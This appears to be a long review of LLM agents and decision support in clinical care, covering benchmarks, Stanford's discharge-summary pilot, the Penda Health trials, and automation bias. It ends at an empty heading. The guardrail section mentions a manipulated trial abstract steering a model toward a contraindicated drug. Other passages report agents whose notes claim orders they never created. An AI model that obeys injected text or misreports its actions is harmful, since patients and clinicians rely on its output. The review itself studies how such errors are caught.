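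Searches of structured data can fail without any visible sign. Knorr, Müller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* that one malformed search term in FHIR can return an empty result instead of an error message. An agent that looks for INR results under the wrong code gets the same reply as for a patient who never had the test. The labels that Kazemzadeh and colleagues propose would not help here, because the software would record the query as successful but empty.

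Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) show in *PatientFlowSynth* how such a failure can improve a score. They work for Oracle Health AI, part of a company that sells record systems, and built 18,000 tasks around 225 synthetic patients. In each task, an agent searches a chart and decides whether the records support a claim, refute it, conflict with each other or provide insufficient evidence. A claim might be that the patient received a vaccine at her most recent completed visit. FHIR marks such a visit as "finished", so a search for "completed" visits doesn't work.

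When the researchers explained this to GPT-5.6 Luna, its success rate rose from 40.7% to 51.3%. But on tasks where the right answer was "insufficient evidence", its agreement with that answer fell from 49.2% to 29.3%. Without the explanation, the agent could fail to find the relevant records and answer "insufficient evidence", which was sometimes correct by accident. A hospital that scored only final answers would have counted those failed searches as successes. With the explanation, the agent found more records but misread some of them.

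The success rates come from strict scoring. An agent fails a task if it includes even one superfluous citation, and its claim that something is absent counts only if it has searched completely. The same standard would suit a discharge summary, where a family doctor will rely on a claim such as "no known allergies".

A discharge summary needs little beyond the chart, but a recommendation may also need a guideline or a drug database. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (Vatsal, Dubey and Singh, 2026) reviewed 49 studies of medical agents and found that about 76% fully implemented the use of outside knowledge. Retrieving a guideline doesn't ensure that it is current or fits the patient. About 98% of the studies had no mechanism for detecting drift, meaning changes over time that make a system less accurate, and about 92% had no way for an event to start the agent. The invented discharge agent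 also lacks this, so the new warfarin order at six in the morning didn't trigger a new draft.

### Drafting, cross-checking and citing

The simplest way to draft a summary is to put all the notes into one prompt. Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues (2026), in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, compared this with MedAgentBrief, a method they developed at Stanford that takes several passes. It first writes a draft from the admission note and the last progress note, then works through the remaining notes in date order, adding important information and tagging each new statement with its source note. A verification pass looks for claims the notes do not support, and software turns the tags into citations. The sequence is fixed and the model doesn't choose its own tools, so despite its name MedAgentBrief is closer to a workflow than to an agent.

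The researchers tested both methods on the records of 30 past patients. For each patient, physicians chose three key facts that a good summary had to contain, such as a new diagnosis or an essential follow-up appointment. With GPT-4o, the single prompt captured 48% of these facts and MedAgentBrief captured 65%. The extra passes improved results for every model tested, but they required more computing and a longer wait. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer reasoning models did better in the same test.

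Adding steps doesn't always help this much. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* found that agents did only marginally better than plain models on simulated diagnostic conversations and medical questions. This may be because a good summary depends on reading every note, whereas an examination question already fits into one prompt.

The drafts contradicted between 10% and 25% of the key facts, depending on the system. One draft described a complicated switch from one blood thinner, fondaparinux, to another, apixaban, as simply starting apixaban. The next doctor would not learn that the patient had already been on a blood thinner, or why the team had changed it. Omissions were more common than contradictions in every system.

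Omissions are harder to detect than invented statements. A cross-check usually takes each statement in the draft summary and looks for its source in the record. This exposes an invented penicillin allergy, because no note mentions one, but it misses a real allergy that the model left out. To find the omission, the checker has to start from the record and decide which of its many entries belong in the summary. Most don't, so this requires clinical judgment about the whole chart.

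Checking citations also won't reveal omissions, because a missing fact has no citation. Even a genuine citation can mislead. The old warfarin dose in the discharge summary did come from the medication list, as it stood at ten past two. In an example from Cuturrufo and colleagues, a model cited the right record, which stated that a patient had not received an HPV vaccination, but reported that the evidence conflicted.

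Grolleau and colleagues check a draft for omissions by having clinicians list the key facts in advance. Ten language models then vote on whether the draft contains each fact. On the GPT-4o drafts, the vote agreed with the majority of seven physicians at least as well as a single physician did. On a scale where 100% is perfect agreement and 0% is no better than chance, the vote scored 81% and single physicians averaged 67%. The method can detect only omissions of listed facts. In this test, the physicians took those facts from the original discharge summary, so the list was unlikely to include anything the summary's author had forgotten.

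### Hard rules and soft norms

Ordinary software can also test a draft against fixed rules, without relying on a model's judgment. Zheng, Chua and colleagues, in *From Guardrails to Compilers*, give the example of a tumour board, where specialists discuss treatment for difficult cancer cases. An agent has to list the drug options for a patient whose bowel cancer has spread. The genomic report shows an activating mutation in KRAS, a gene involved in cell growth. This mutation rules out the drug cetuximab, which blocks a growth signal earlier in the same pathway, but a language model might still suggest it.

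In the proposed design, the software fetches the patient's mutation and medication list, and the model drafts possible treatments. The software then checks each treatment against a list of forbidden combinations. If the model suggests cetuximab for a patient with a KRAS mutation, the software blocks the recommendation, issues a warning and logs the event. It does this whatever the model writes, even if a manipulated trial abstract prompted the suggestion.

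Zheng and colleagues want software to enforce hard rules like this one, but they treat other guideline recommendations as soft norms because an oncologist may have good reason to depart from them, such as when a patient has run out of standard treatments. The software then allows the override but requires a reason and the name of the responsible clinician.

It is not always obvious which rules should be hard blocks and which should be warnings. Zheng and colleagues' hard rules include a ban on prescribing drugs with major interactions to patients on warfarin. The pneumonia patient was taking an antibiotic that strengthened her warfarin, so her doctors checked her INR and lowered the dose. A hard block could have denied her a suitable antibiotic. But doctors stop paying attention to warnings if they see too many. Zheng and colleagues cite override rates of about 90% for alerts not tailored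 to the patient. They also cite a 2024 trial by Bakker and colleagues in which tailored alerts reduced high-risk drug combinations in intensive care.

A rule also depends on accurate data that the software can read. If the KRAS result exists only in a scanned report, or the laboratory recorded it wrongly, the software may fail to block cetuximab. Many guideline passages are too ambiguous to encode. Cancer guidelines can also change several times a year, so someone has to keep the encoded rules up to date. Zheng and colleagues propose testing each version on past patients to see how often it wrongly blocks or permits a treatment.

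Rules can catch predictable omissions. For example, a hospital could reject any discharge summary for a patient on warfarin if it lacks the current dose or the date of the next INR test. But such a rule would not show that a particular patient's mild anaemia should be mentioned.

Zheng and colleagues "do not claim an implemented system" for the tumour-board design, so no one has yet measured what it would catch, how often it would block good suggestions or how much it would slow the work.

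After these checks, the workflow presents the draft to the physician. The layout affects which remaining errors she can find. The draft labels failed queries and gives the source and time of each statement, which shows her where to look but doesn't ensure that she does.

### The Stanford pilot

MedAgentBrief has also been tested in ordinary hospital work, in a trial that Stanford researchers published in *JAMA Network Open* in May 2026. The ten-week pilot began in August 2025 on a 24-bed unit and involved 11 hospitalists, physicians who specialise in treating inpatients. They received the drafts by secure email each morning and were free to ignore them, according to Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026).

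Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the drafts overnight from the physicians' notes. It wrote a new draft for each patient every night, producing 1,274 summaries for 384 discharges. Physicians used its text in 219 (57%) of those discharges. A draft could include a laboratory result or a new order only if a physician had mentioned it in a note, so this system would also have missed the six o'clock warfarin change.

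The physicians gave safety feedback on 100 unedited summaries. They reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations, or invented content, in 2%. They rated 88% as having no potential for harm. Of the other 12 summaries, 11 had some potential for mild harm, which the physicians mostly considered unlikely. (Stanford University's account gives 21 for mild harm, which cannot be right, since the ratings would then add up to more than 100.)

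One physician rated a summary as likely to cause moderate harm. It correctly reported a switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but omitted that the patient had already finished a nine-day course and was taking the oral drug to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. Two independent investigators later judged that the summary posed no risk. Checking its statements one by one would probably not have caught the omission.

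TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* quotes the paper on the three usual kinds of omission: plans for stable chronic conditions, uncertainty about the diagnosis, and details that the draft mentioned but didn't emphasise enough. The paper adds that these omissions "were identifiable during physician review". But the study could count only the omissions a physician had identified, so this is less reassuring than it sounds.

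The 100 summaries were not a random sample either. Physicians commented on 88 of the 219 they used but only 12 of the 165 they didn't, so there is little feedback on the drafts they rejected, which may have been the worst. But the drafts sometimes included details a physician might have missed. April Liang, a hospitalist and one of the researchers, recalled a draft that highlighted a patient's anaemia, which was not central to the hospital stay but mattered to the family doctor.

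Physicians thought the tool saved much more time than the record system's logs showed. On average they estimated that it saved more than ten minutes per summary, and nearly a third estimated more than 15. Of the seven physicians whose logs allowed a before-and-after comparison, five became faster, by at most 2.9 minutes per summary, and two became slower, by up to 1.5 minutes. The researchers think revising a draft felt easier than writing one from scratch. The logs may also have missed some of the benefit, since they measured time spent in discharge summaries and not necessarily time spent reading old notes.

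Average burnout scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, although two of the ten physicians who completed both surveys reported more burnout. With so few physicians and no control group, the pilot can't show that the tool caused the improvement. The hospital kept using MedAgentBrief for another six months, then replaced it in April 2026 with a similar tool from its record-system supplier. The pilot's results may not apply to the new tool.

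The pilot also doesn't show whether physicians' own summaries are any better. Two earlier studies compared physicians' summaries with a model's and disagreed about completeness. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) examined 100 hospital stays at UCSF and found the model's versions less comprehensive. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) found that the model's drafts at New York University were at least as complete as the physicians' and needed less editing. But the model's text had more errors overall in the UCSF study and more invented content in the New York study.

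### Testing agents in realistic record systems

Summarising notes is easier than much of the work hospitals might want to give an agent. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin et al., 2026) tested agents on longer jobs in which they have to search a record, reach a clinical judgment, place orders and document a plan. The 100 tasks come from real cases in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for advice, and a panel of 11 physicians reviewed them. The agents used altered, de-identified Stanford records in a working FHIR system, and the average task took 27 tool calls.

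In a sample task, a patient whose adrenal glands produce too little cortisol reports fatigue and unstable blood pressure. The agent must find her hydrocortisone doses and recent results, judge whether the dose is too low, propose a new one, order a cardiology referral, plan for the possibility that she doesn't improve, and write everything up. Each of these six steps is a checkpoint, and the agent must pass all six to pass the task. Software checks that the referral exists, while a language model grades most of the clinical reasoning against a set of criteria. In a run published on the project's website, Claude Opus 4.6 passed two of the six checkpoints.

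GPT-5.5 did best of the 12 models tested, completing 46.3% of tasks in a single attempt and 28% in all three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 came next with 31.7% and 18%. The best open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, completed 18.7% and 6%. Liu and colleagues' leaderboard has no results for models released after April 2026, so the best current systems may well do better.

Averaged over the models, clinical reasoning accounted for about half of the failed checkpoints, and retrieving data from the record system accounted for about 12%. On closer review, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached few outright wrong conclusions. More often, they had the right general idea but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. Agents also wrote the correct action in their notes but never created the order. A fixed rule could catch many of these missing orders by comparing the orders named in the note with those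 in the system.

These scores are a good reason not to let such agents work alone, but they are a weaker measure of how useful the agents would be to a physician. A plan that fails one checkpoint gets the same score as one that fails all of them, though a physician might easily add a missing follow-up date. No physician took part in the test, and it did not include discharge summaries.

Other benchmarks also show weaknesses in this kind of work. *CHI-Bench* (2026) tested 30 combinations of models and agent software on long administrative healthcare tasks governed by many policies, including requests for insurers to approve treatment, and concluded that agents' abilities on programming tests do not transfer well to these workflows. Training can help with narrower tasks. On FHIR-AgentBench, a set of questions about hospital records, OpenAI's o4-mini had the best original result, at about 50%.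 Knorr and colleagues reached 77% with a much smaller model trained on the same kind of questions. Part of what the model learned was how that record system stores its data, so a hospital with different conventions might not get the same gain.

### How errors compound

Long tasks are difficult partly because small error rates add up. Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to prepare a draft and gets each one right 99% of the time. If the steps are independent, all 20 will go right about 82% of the time (0.99^20), so nearly one draft in five would contain an error. To get 99% of drafts entirely right, each step would have to succeed about 99.95% of the time.

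Steps in a real workflow are rarely independent. If the agent misses the kidney results, its assessment of the kidneys will be wrong, and so may its advice on drug doses. Liu and colleagues found that documentation failures came mainly from such cascades, in which an earlier mistake spoils later work. What this does to the 82% depends on what the 99% measures:

- If each step succeeds 99% of the time when everything before it has gone right, the result is still 82%. Cascades then make the bad drafts worse without making them more common.
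- If 99% is each step's average over all drafts, including those that have already gone wrong, the share of flawless drafts can be anywhere from 80% to 99%. It is 80% if no draft has more than one error, and 99% if all the errors fall in the same drafts.

An agent's repeated attempts at the same task aren't independent. If GPT-5.5 had the same 46.3% chance on every PhysicianBench task and its attempts were independent, it would have passed all three attempts on about 10% of tasks. The actual figure was 28%, because some tasks were consistently easier for it than others. Rerunning an agent is therefore least likely to help on the tasks it fails most often. A check by the same model may also miss the same errors.

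Checks during the work can stop an error before later steps build on it. Suppose the 20 steps are divided into four blocks of five, with a check after each block that catches 80% of faulty blocks and raises no false alarms. Each block it catches gets one more try. If the second try is as reliable as the first and independent of it, the share of flawless drafts rises from 82% to about 95%. If the second try always repeats the mistake, the share stays at 82%, but the workflow can still warn the physician about most of the flawed drafts.

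One check makes sense right after the search for records, because every later step depends on the records found. A second belongs at the end, because the record may have changed since the agent read it. When the ward physician opens the discharge summary at half past eight, ordinary software could compare its medication list with the current orders and highlight every difference, without using a language model. This comparison would have caught the outdated warfarin dose.

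## Trials of experts who decide with a model's help

Some errors pass every automatic check and reach the physician in the draft. Her review corrects some wrong drafts but introduces errors into some correct ones. A short calculation shows how good a reviewer must be for her review to benefit patients.

### When review raises accuracy

Let p be the share of drafts that are wrong, and let d and f again be the expert's catch rate and wrongful override rate. After review, the correct drafts are the good ones she left alone plus the bad ones she fixed:

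accuracy after review = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p·d

Without review, accuracy is simply 1 − p. Review therefore raises accuracy only when p·d is larger than (1 − p)·f.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, and the physician corrects 40% of the wrong drafts but introduces errors into 5% of the right ones. She fixes 40 drafts and spoils 45, so accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%.

The same physician has a very different effect on better or worse drafts:

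| Share of drafts that are wrong | Accuracy without review | Accuracy after review (d = 40%, f = 5%) | How many times larger than f d must be for review to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 78.5% | 2.3 |
| 10% | 90% | 89.5% | 9 |
| 2% | 98% | 93.9% | 49 |

With these rates, her review helps as long as more than about 11% of drafts are wrong. If the hospital then installs a better model, her review can start doing more harm than good even if she works the same way. Both rates would probably change too. A physician who rarely finds a mistake may edit less, so the 93.9% is likely too pessimistic. The formula also counts every error equally, but a physician who fixes 40 dangerous doses while making 45 slightly misleading edits has still helped her patients.

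Most trials compare experts who have a model's help with experts who don't. Suppose the physician gets 80% of cases right when she works alone and 89.5% with the drafts. Such a trial would show a real gain of 9.5 percentage points, but her patients would have done slightly better with the unreviewed drafts. A trial can detect this only if it also scores the system alone on the same cases.

### The first study at Penda Health

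The largest body of evidence from real care comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi with more than 1,000 patient visits a day. Clinical officers, who train for three years rather than completing a medical degree, treat most of the patients. In 2024 Penda gave them a button that sent the current visit to a language model for feedback, but they used it in only about 60% of visits. The next version, AI Consult, automatically sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever an officer finishes a field in the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications. The model returns advice and a colour. Green means no concerns, yellow is a warning the officer may open, and red is a pop-up the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

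Here the officer writes first and the model reviews, which reverses the order in the discharge summary. The formula still works, but p is now the share of the officer's own plans that are wrong, and d depends on both whether the model flags the error and whether the officer acts on the flag.

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied the rollout of AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. They report 39,849 visits, although the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, which is about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits.

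This result also depended on Penda's efforts to get officers to act on the alerts. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, even though the software logged alerts in the comparison group without showing them. Officers who could see the alerts were therefore acting on few of them. Penda made the software faster, appointed respected colleagues at each clinic to promote it, coached officers individually and showed them how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts then fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors rose from 4% in the first month, which could have been chance, to 13%.

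The study has two main weaknesses. First, the physicians rated only the visit notes, and AI Consult prompts officers to write more. By the end of the study, a typical note had 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. Second, two physicians rating the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error. Their standard was strict, since the published figures imply that they found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without AI Consult. Yet when Penda phoned patients about a week later, only 4.3% of those who answered in the comparison group said they were not feeling better. The figure was 3.8% in the AI Consult group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the errors the physicians found evidently had no effect that a patient would notice within a week.

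The patients' answers are also an imperfect measure. About 60% of patients didn't answer the call. Patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterward (7.9%, compared with 12.3% of patients given only appropriate ones), perhaps because they had wanted the medicines.

Officers with AI Consult also triggered fewer red alerts in the first place over time, down from 45% of visits to 35%. Korom and colleagues think the officers learned from the feedback to avoid some mistakes. The officers may also have learned to write notes that the model accepts. Korom and colleagues raise a similar concern about a separate analysis, in which language models' ratings of the notes showed a larger benefit than the physicians' ratings did. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and employed several of the researchers.

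### The randomized trial at Penda

A trial that tested patient outcomes more directly began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports the results. The trial randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Randomizing officers instead of patients, called cluster randomization, made sense because an officer can't forget the tool's advice between one patient and the next.

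The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Family physicians who did not know which officers had the tool judged each reported event.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. In these raw totals, the odds of failure were about 8% higher with the tool. But after the trial's adjustment, the odds were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

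An invented example with two clinics shows how the raw and adjusted results can point in opposite directions:

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, where treatment fails more often | 20 of 500 (4.0%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B, where treatment fails less often | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 4 of 500 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics together | 30 of 1,500 (2.0%) | 34 of 1,500 (2.3%) |

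The tool does better at each clinic but worse overall because most of its patients come from Clinic A. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Patients in the real trial were also unevenly split. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with AI Consult saw 1,088 of the patients in the analysis, and officers without it saw 401. At the Pipeline clinic, they saw 90 and 585, respectively. If treatment generally fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman, the raw totals make the tool look worse than it is. The adjusted analysis accounts for differences between clinics and between officers. Simpson's paradox is the most likely explanation for the reversal, but confirming it would require the failure counts for each clinic.

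The adjusted result is the better estimate. It corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the plausible range runs from 13 fewer to one more, so it doesn't establish a benefit. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate toward the overall average.

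Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it was too small to detect a modest benefit or rule out rare harms. Seventeen patients died or went to hospital in the group without AI Consult and 14 in the group with it, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. The trial would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such events.

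### Why better notes did not bring better outcomes

The trial again found better notes. In a sample of 2,000 visits, officers with AI Consult had about 70% higher odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of notes. However, this did not clearly reduce treatment failure.

The officers' behaviour changed less than their notes. Among patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it. The trial found no clear difference in whether antibiotics were used correctly, or in the diagnosis or treatment of high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, while the model cost about 4 cents per patient.

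A better prescription often makes no visible difference within two weeks. Most patients at a primary care clinic recover anyway, and the 2% failure rate left few failures to prevent. Better control of blood pressure would take years to improve patients' health. Their health also depends on what happens outside the clinic, including whether they take their medicines. Penda already audited its officers' work, so the same tool might help more at a clinic with lower standards.

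The officers also ignored much of the advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the model's outputs that came with red alerts:

| What the panel reviewed | Result |
|---|---|
| The model's advice | 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.0% neutral, 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree |
| What the officer did with it | 19.5% followed it fully, 57.3% partly, 23.2% not at all |
| Whether the officer's response was justified | 28.4% justified, 71.6% not justified |

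If the panel was right, AI Consult lost more of its possible benefit because officers didn't fully follow good advice than because they followed bad advice. In the formula, d was low mainly because of what happened after the model flagged a problem. But an officer who has examined the patient may know something the notes leave out, so some of the "unjustified" responses may have been sensible. Officers in the first study also complained about unsuitable alerts. One said the tool rated his injections red even after he had recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medication down.

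Two differences between the studies may help explain the weaker result. In the first study, Penda pushed officers hard to act on the alerts, whereas the trial added no incentives to do so. Half of Penda's officers had also used AI Consult until four days before the trial, so some of those randomized to work without it had probably already learned from it. That would make the two groups more alike and the tool's benefit look smaller.

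The Gates Foundation funded the trial. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda, and OpenAI provided computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

### Complex heart disease

At Penda, the model supported staff who had fairly short training. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could help doctors who were already specialists. The study used AMIE, an experimental medical system that Google built on its Gemini 2.0 Flash model. AMIE can search for information and criticise its own answers before it gives them.

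The cases came from 107 past patients at a Stanford centre for inherited heart disease. Two of nine general cardiologists assessed each case, one with AMIE and one without. Both saw the test reports and the original heart scans and tracings, while AMIE saw only the reports. The cardiologist with AMIE could also read its assessment and ask AMIE questions about it in a chat window. Three subspecialists in inherited heart disease then compared the two cardiologists' written assessments without knowing which was which.

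The subspecialists preferred the assessment written with AMIE in 46.7% of cases and the one written without it in 32.7%. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assessments with AMIE and 24.3% of those without. Important content was missing from 17.8% and 37.4%, respectively. Preferences were clearest for the management plans and the choice of further tests. The two groups were about even on diagnosis.

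AMIE mostly helped the cardiologists to be thorough, but some subspecialists complained of excessive detail and overreaching diagnoses. In 6.5% of cases, the cardiologists reported a hallucination that was probably clinically significant. In one, AMIE reported a nonexistent abnormality in the muscle of the left ventricle, then retracted it when the cardiologist questioned it. In another, AMIE, which did not have the test dates, concluded that one of two measurements of heart function must be wrong because they disagreed. The cardiologist checked the chart and found that both were right, because the patient had been treated between the tests.

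These examples show that cardiologists can catch such errors, but not how many they missed. Researchers can measure that by planting errors. The trial also had only nine cardiologists, and their assessments did not affect anyone's care.

### Referrals in two Chinese hospitals

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in real care with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Many patients there see a hospital specialist without first seeing a family doctor. Before the appointment, a chatbot called PreA asked the patient about their symptoms for about three and a half minutes. It then wrote a report for the specialist with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests.

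Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA on their own, compared with 4.41 minutes when they had not used it, a reduction of 28.7%. Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each PreA report, compared with four seconds on the reports for other patients. Including this reading time reduces the saving to about 24%. Patients who had used PreA found communication with the doctor easier, although they knew which group they were in. A third group used PreA with help from staff and had similar results, which suggests that most patients could manage without help.

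Specialists rated the usefulness of PreA's reports at 3.69 out of 5, compared with 1.73 for the usual reports, which gave only the patient's age and sex. The trial therefore shows that a history is more useful than almost no information, but it didn't compare PreA with a referral letter from a family doctor or a few questions from a nurse.

Tao and colleagues also checked whether the specialists were simply copying the chatbot. Software did hardly better than chance at telling from a specialist's notes whether the patient had used PreA, which the team takes as strong evidence against direct copying. The result also gives no sign that the specialists made better decisions. The trial measured time and experience, and did not follow patients to see whether they recovered sooner.

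### Which experts gain most

In the formula, a physician who is often wrong on her own has more to gain from a good draft. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in stroke care. The system was meant to help doctors choose between a clot-dissolving drug, a procedure to remove the clot and standard medical treatment. Twelve physicians chose treatments for 161 recent stroke cases, either with or without its recommendation. The study counted a choice as correct if it matched the decision of the hospital's own team of specialists.

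The physicians chose the correct treatment in 73.1% of cases without the system and 88.6% with it. The gains depended on who they were:

| Physicians | Correct without the system | Correct with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Junior, not stroke specialists | 60.0% | 84.6% |
| Senior, not stroke specialists | 66.7% | 85.0% |
| Junior stroke specialists | 66.7% | 83.3% |

For the most expert specialists, the gain was not statistically significant, probably because they were already doing well.

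Yan and colleagues report an odds ratio of 2.86, but its confidence interval of 2.27 to 3.60 looks too narrow. They write that a single physician assessed each case once, which implies only 161 decisions. If those were split evenly between the two groups, the interval would be roughly 1.2 to 6.7. The reported interval could be right only if the physicians made many more decisions than the description suggests. The overall benefit may well be real, but the differences between types of physician are much less certain.

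Other studies only partly support the pattern. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's list of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. Misleading lists greatly reduced the benefit. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, senior physicians gained almost as much as less senior ones. After seeing suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, senior physicians improved from 59% to 83% correct and less senior physicians from 42% to 69%. However, all 42 physicians saw the same 40 cases twice, and no comparison group reviewed the cases again without suggestions, so some of the improvement may have come from having more time to think.

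The wording and layout of a model's advice may matter as much as the physician's experience. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several formats of advice in radiology. Physicians who saw the model's standard answer were 5 percentage points more accurate than those without help, and physicians who saw a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate. Physicians with advice did better overall, but both of these differences could have been due to chance.

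A model's help can also raise a physician's confidence more than her accuracy. In a preprint trial of the diagnostic assistant Prof. Valmed, reported by RheumNow, physicians with the tool took an average of 94 seconds to reach a diagnosis, compared with 206 seconds for those using their own resources. But the physicians were more confident than their accuracy justified, and the tool increased their confidence further. An overconfident physician sees less reason to check the model's next answer carefully.

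### What the trials have and have not tested

The first randomized trials in this field tested GPT-4 on written cases. Goh and colleagues first found no clear benefit for diagnosis, then found in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025) that it helped physicians plan patients' care. Both trials are now mainly of historical interest because they tested GPT-4 in a chat window, and newer models have long surpassed it. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (June 2026) still calls the evidence from realistic settings limited and mixed.

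The later trials differ in how close they came to real care and in what the model did:

| Study | Cases | Main measure | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues | Real care | Errors in the notes | Gave one answer for each field of the record |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Real care | Treatment failure within 14 days | Gave one answer for each field of the record |
| Tao and colleagues | Real care | Consultation time and ratings by patients and doctors | Interviewed the patient, then wrote a report |
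| O’Sullivan and colleagues | Records of past patients | Subspecialists' ratings of written assessments | Searched, criticised its own draft and answered questions |
| Yan and colleagues | Summaries of recent cases | Agreement with the hospital team's decision | Followed a fixed sequence of steps |

The second Penda study was the only one whose main measure was patients' health, and the only one that found no clear benefit. The benefits in the other studies still matter, because shorter consultations help in a crowded hospital and choosing the right stroke treatment can prevent disability. But better notes or better answers to written cases are not evidence that patients recover more often.

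None of these trials tested an agent that chooses its own steps when working in a hospital's record system. AMIE comes closest, because it could search for information. The stroke system is called "multiagent", but it always summarises the case, then reasons through the guidelines, then picks from four answers. These fixed steps make it a workflow in the terminology used for the discharge summary.

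In the stroke study, each case was a single paragraph, so the physician could compare the recommendation with everything the model had read. An agent that drafts a discharge summary may have searched hundreds of pages and missed an important note. To notice the omission, the physician would have to search the record herself. Her catch rate would probably be lower than in a trial where all the evidence fits on one screen, although nobody appears to have measured the difference in a randomized trial.

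### What the pooled results show

Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues (2025) combined the results of trials in which physicians made diagnoses with and without a language model. The first version of their preprint covered 15 studies and 498 physicians, and found an average benefit of 0.20 standard deviations (Hedges' g). By September 2026, an update covered 42 studies and found an average benefit of 0.22, according to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026). If scores follow a bell curve, a benefit of 0.22 means that an average physician with a model's help would do better than about 59% of physicians without it.

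The estimate barely changed as the number of studies nearly tripled, which makes a small average benefit more believable. But the benefit varied widely between medical fields and models, and most of the studies were preprints or took place in simulated settings.

An older and broader meta-analysis seems to contradict this. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers many kinds of AI and task, not just medicine. According to MIT Sloan, it includes 106 experiments with 370 separate results. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks, while creative tasks looked more promising.

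The two findings are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. One example is the physician who gets 80% of cases right alone, 90% with unreviewed drafts and 89.5% when she reviews them. Tretow and colleagues would count the 89.5% as a success because they compare it with what she gets alone, while Vaccaro and colleagues would count it as a failure because they compare it with the result from unreviewed drafts. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system needs the first comparison, and one that already has it and is deciding whether to keep the review needs the second.

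Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI. One reason, based on the formula, is that when many drafts are wrong, an expert has more errors to fix and fewer good drafts to spoil. A person who is better than the system may also be better at recognising when to overrule it.

Their experiments predate today's models, and the average result may not apply to people who have worked with a system for months. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that experiments should give people more chance to learn to work with an AI system. The first Penda study somewhat supports this, since the reduction in treatment errors tripled after the first month. But Penda had fixed the slow software and coached the officers in the meantime, so practice alone may not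 explain the improvement.

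## Why experts miss a model's errors, and what helps them catch more

A physician who reviews a draft may accept an error she could easily have caught, such as an outdated warfarin dose. She may also leave something out, such as a patient's anaemia, because the draft didn't mention it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls these errors of commission and omission, and treats both as signs of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns that human review relies on reviewers being effective and consistent, which they aren't always.

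Most experiments on automation bias give experts wrong recommendations and count how often the experts follow them, which measures errors of commission. There is much less evidence on omissions, although they were the most common fault in Stanford's discharge summaries.

### A trial with planted errors

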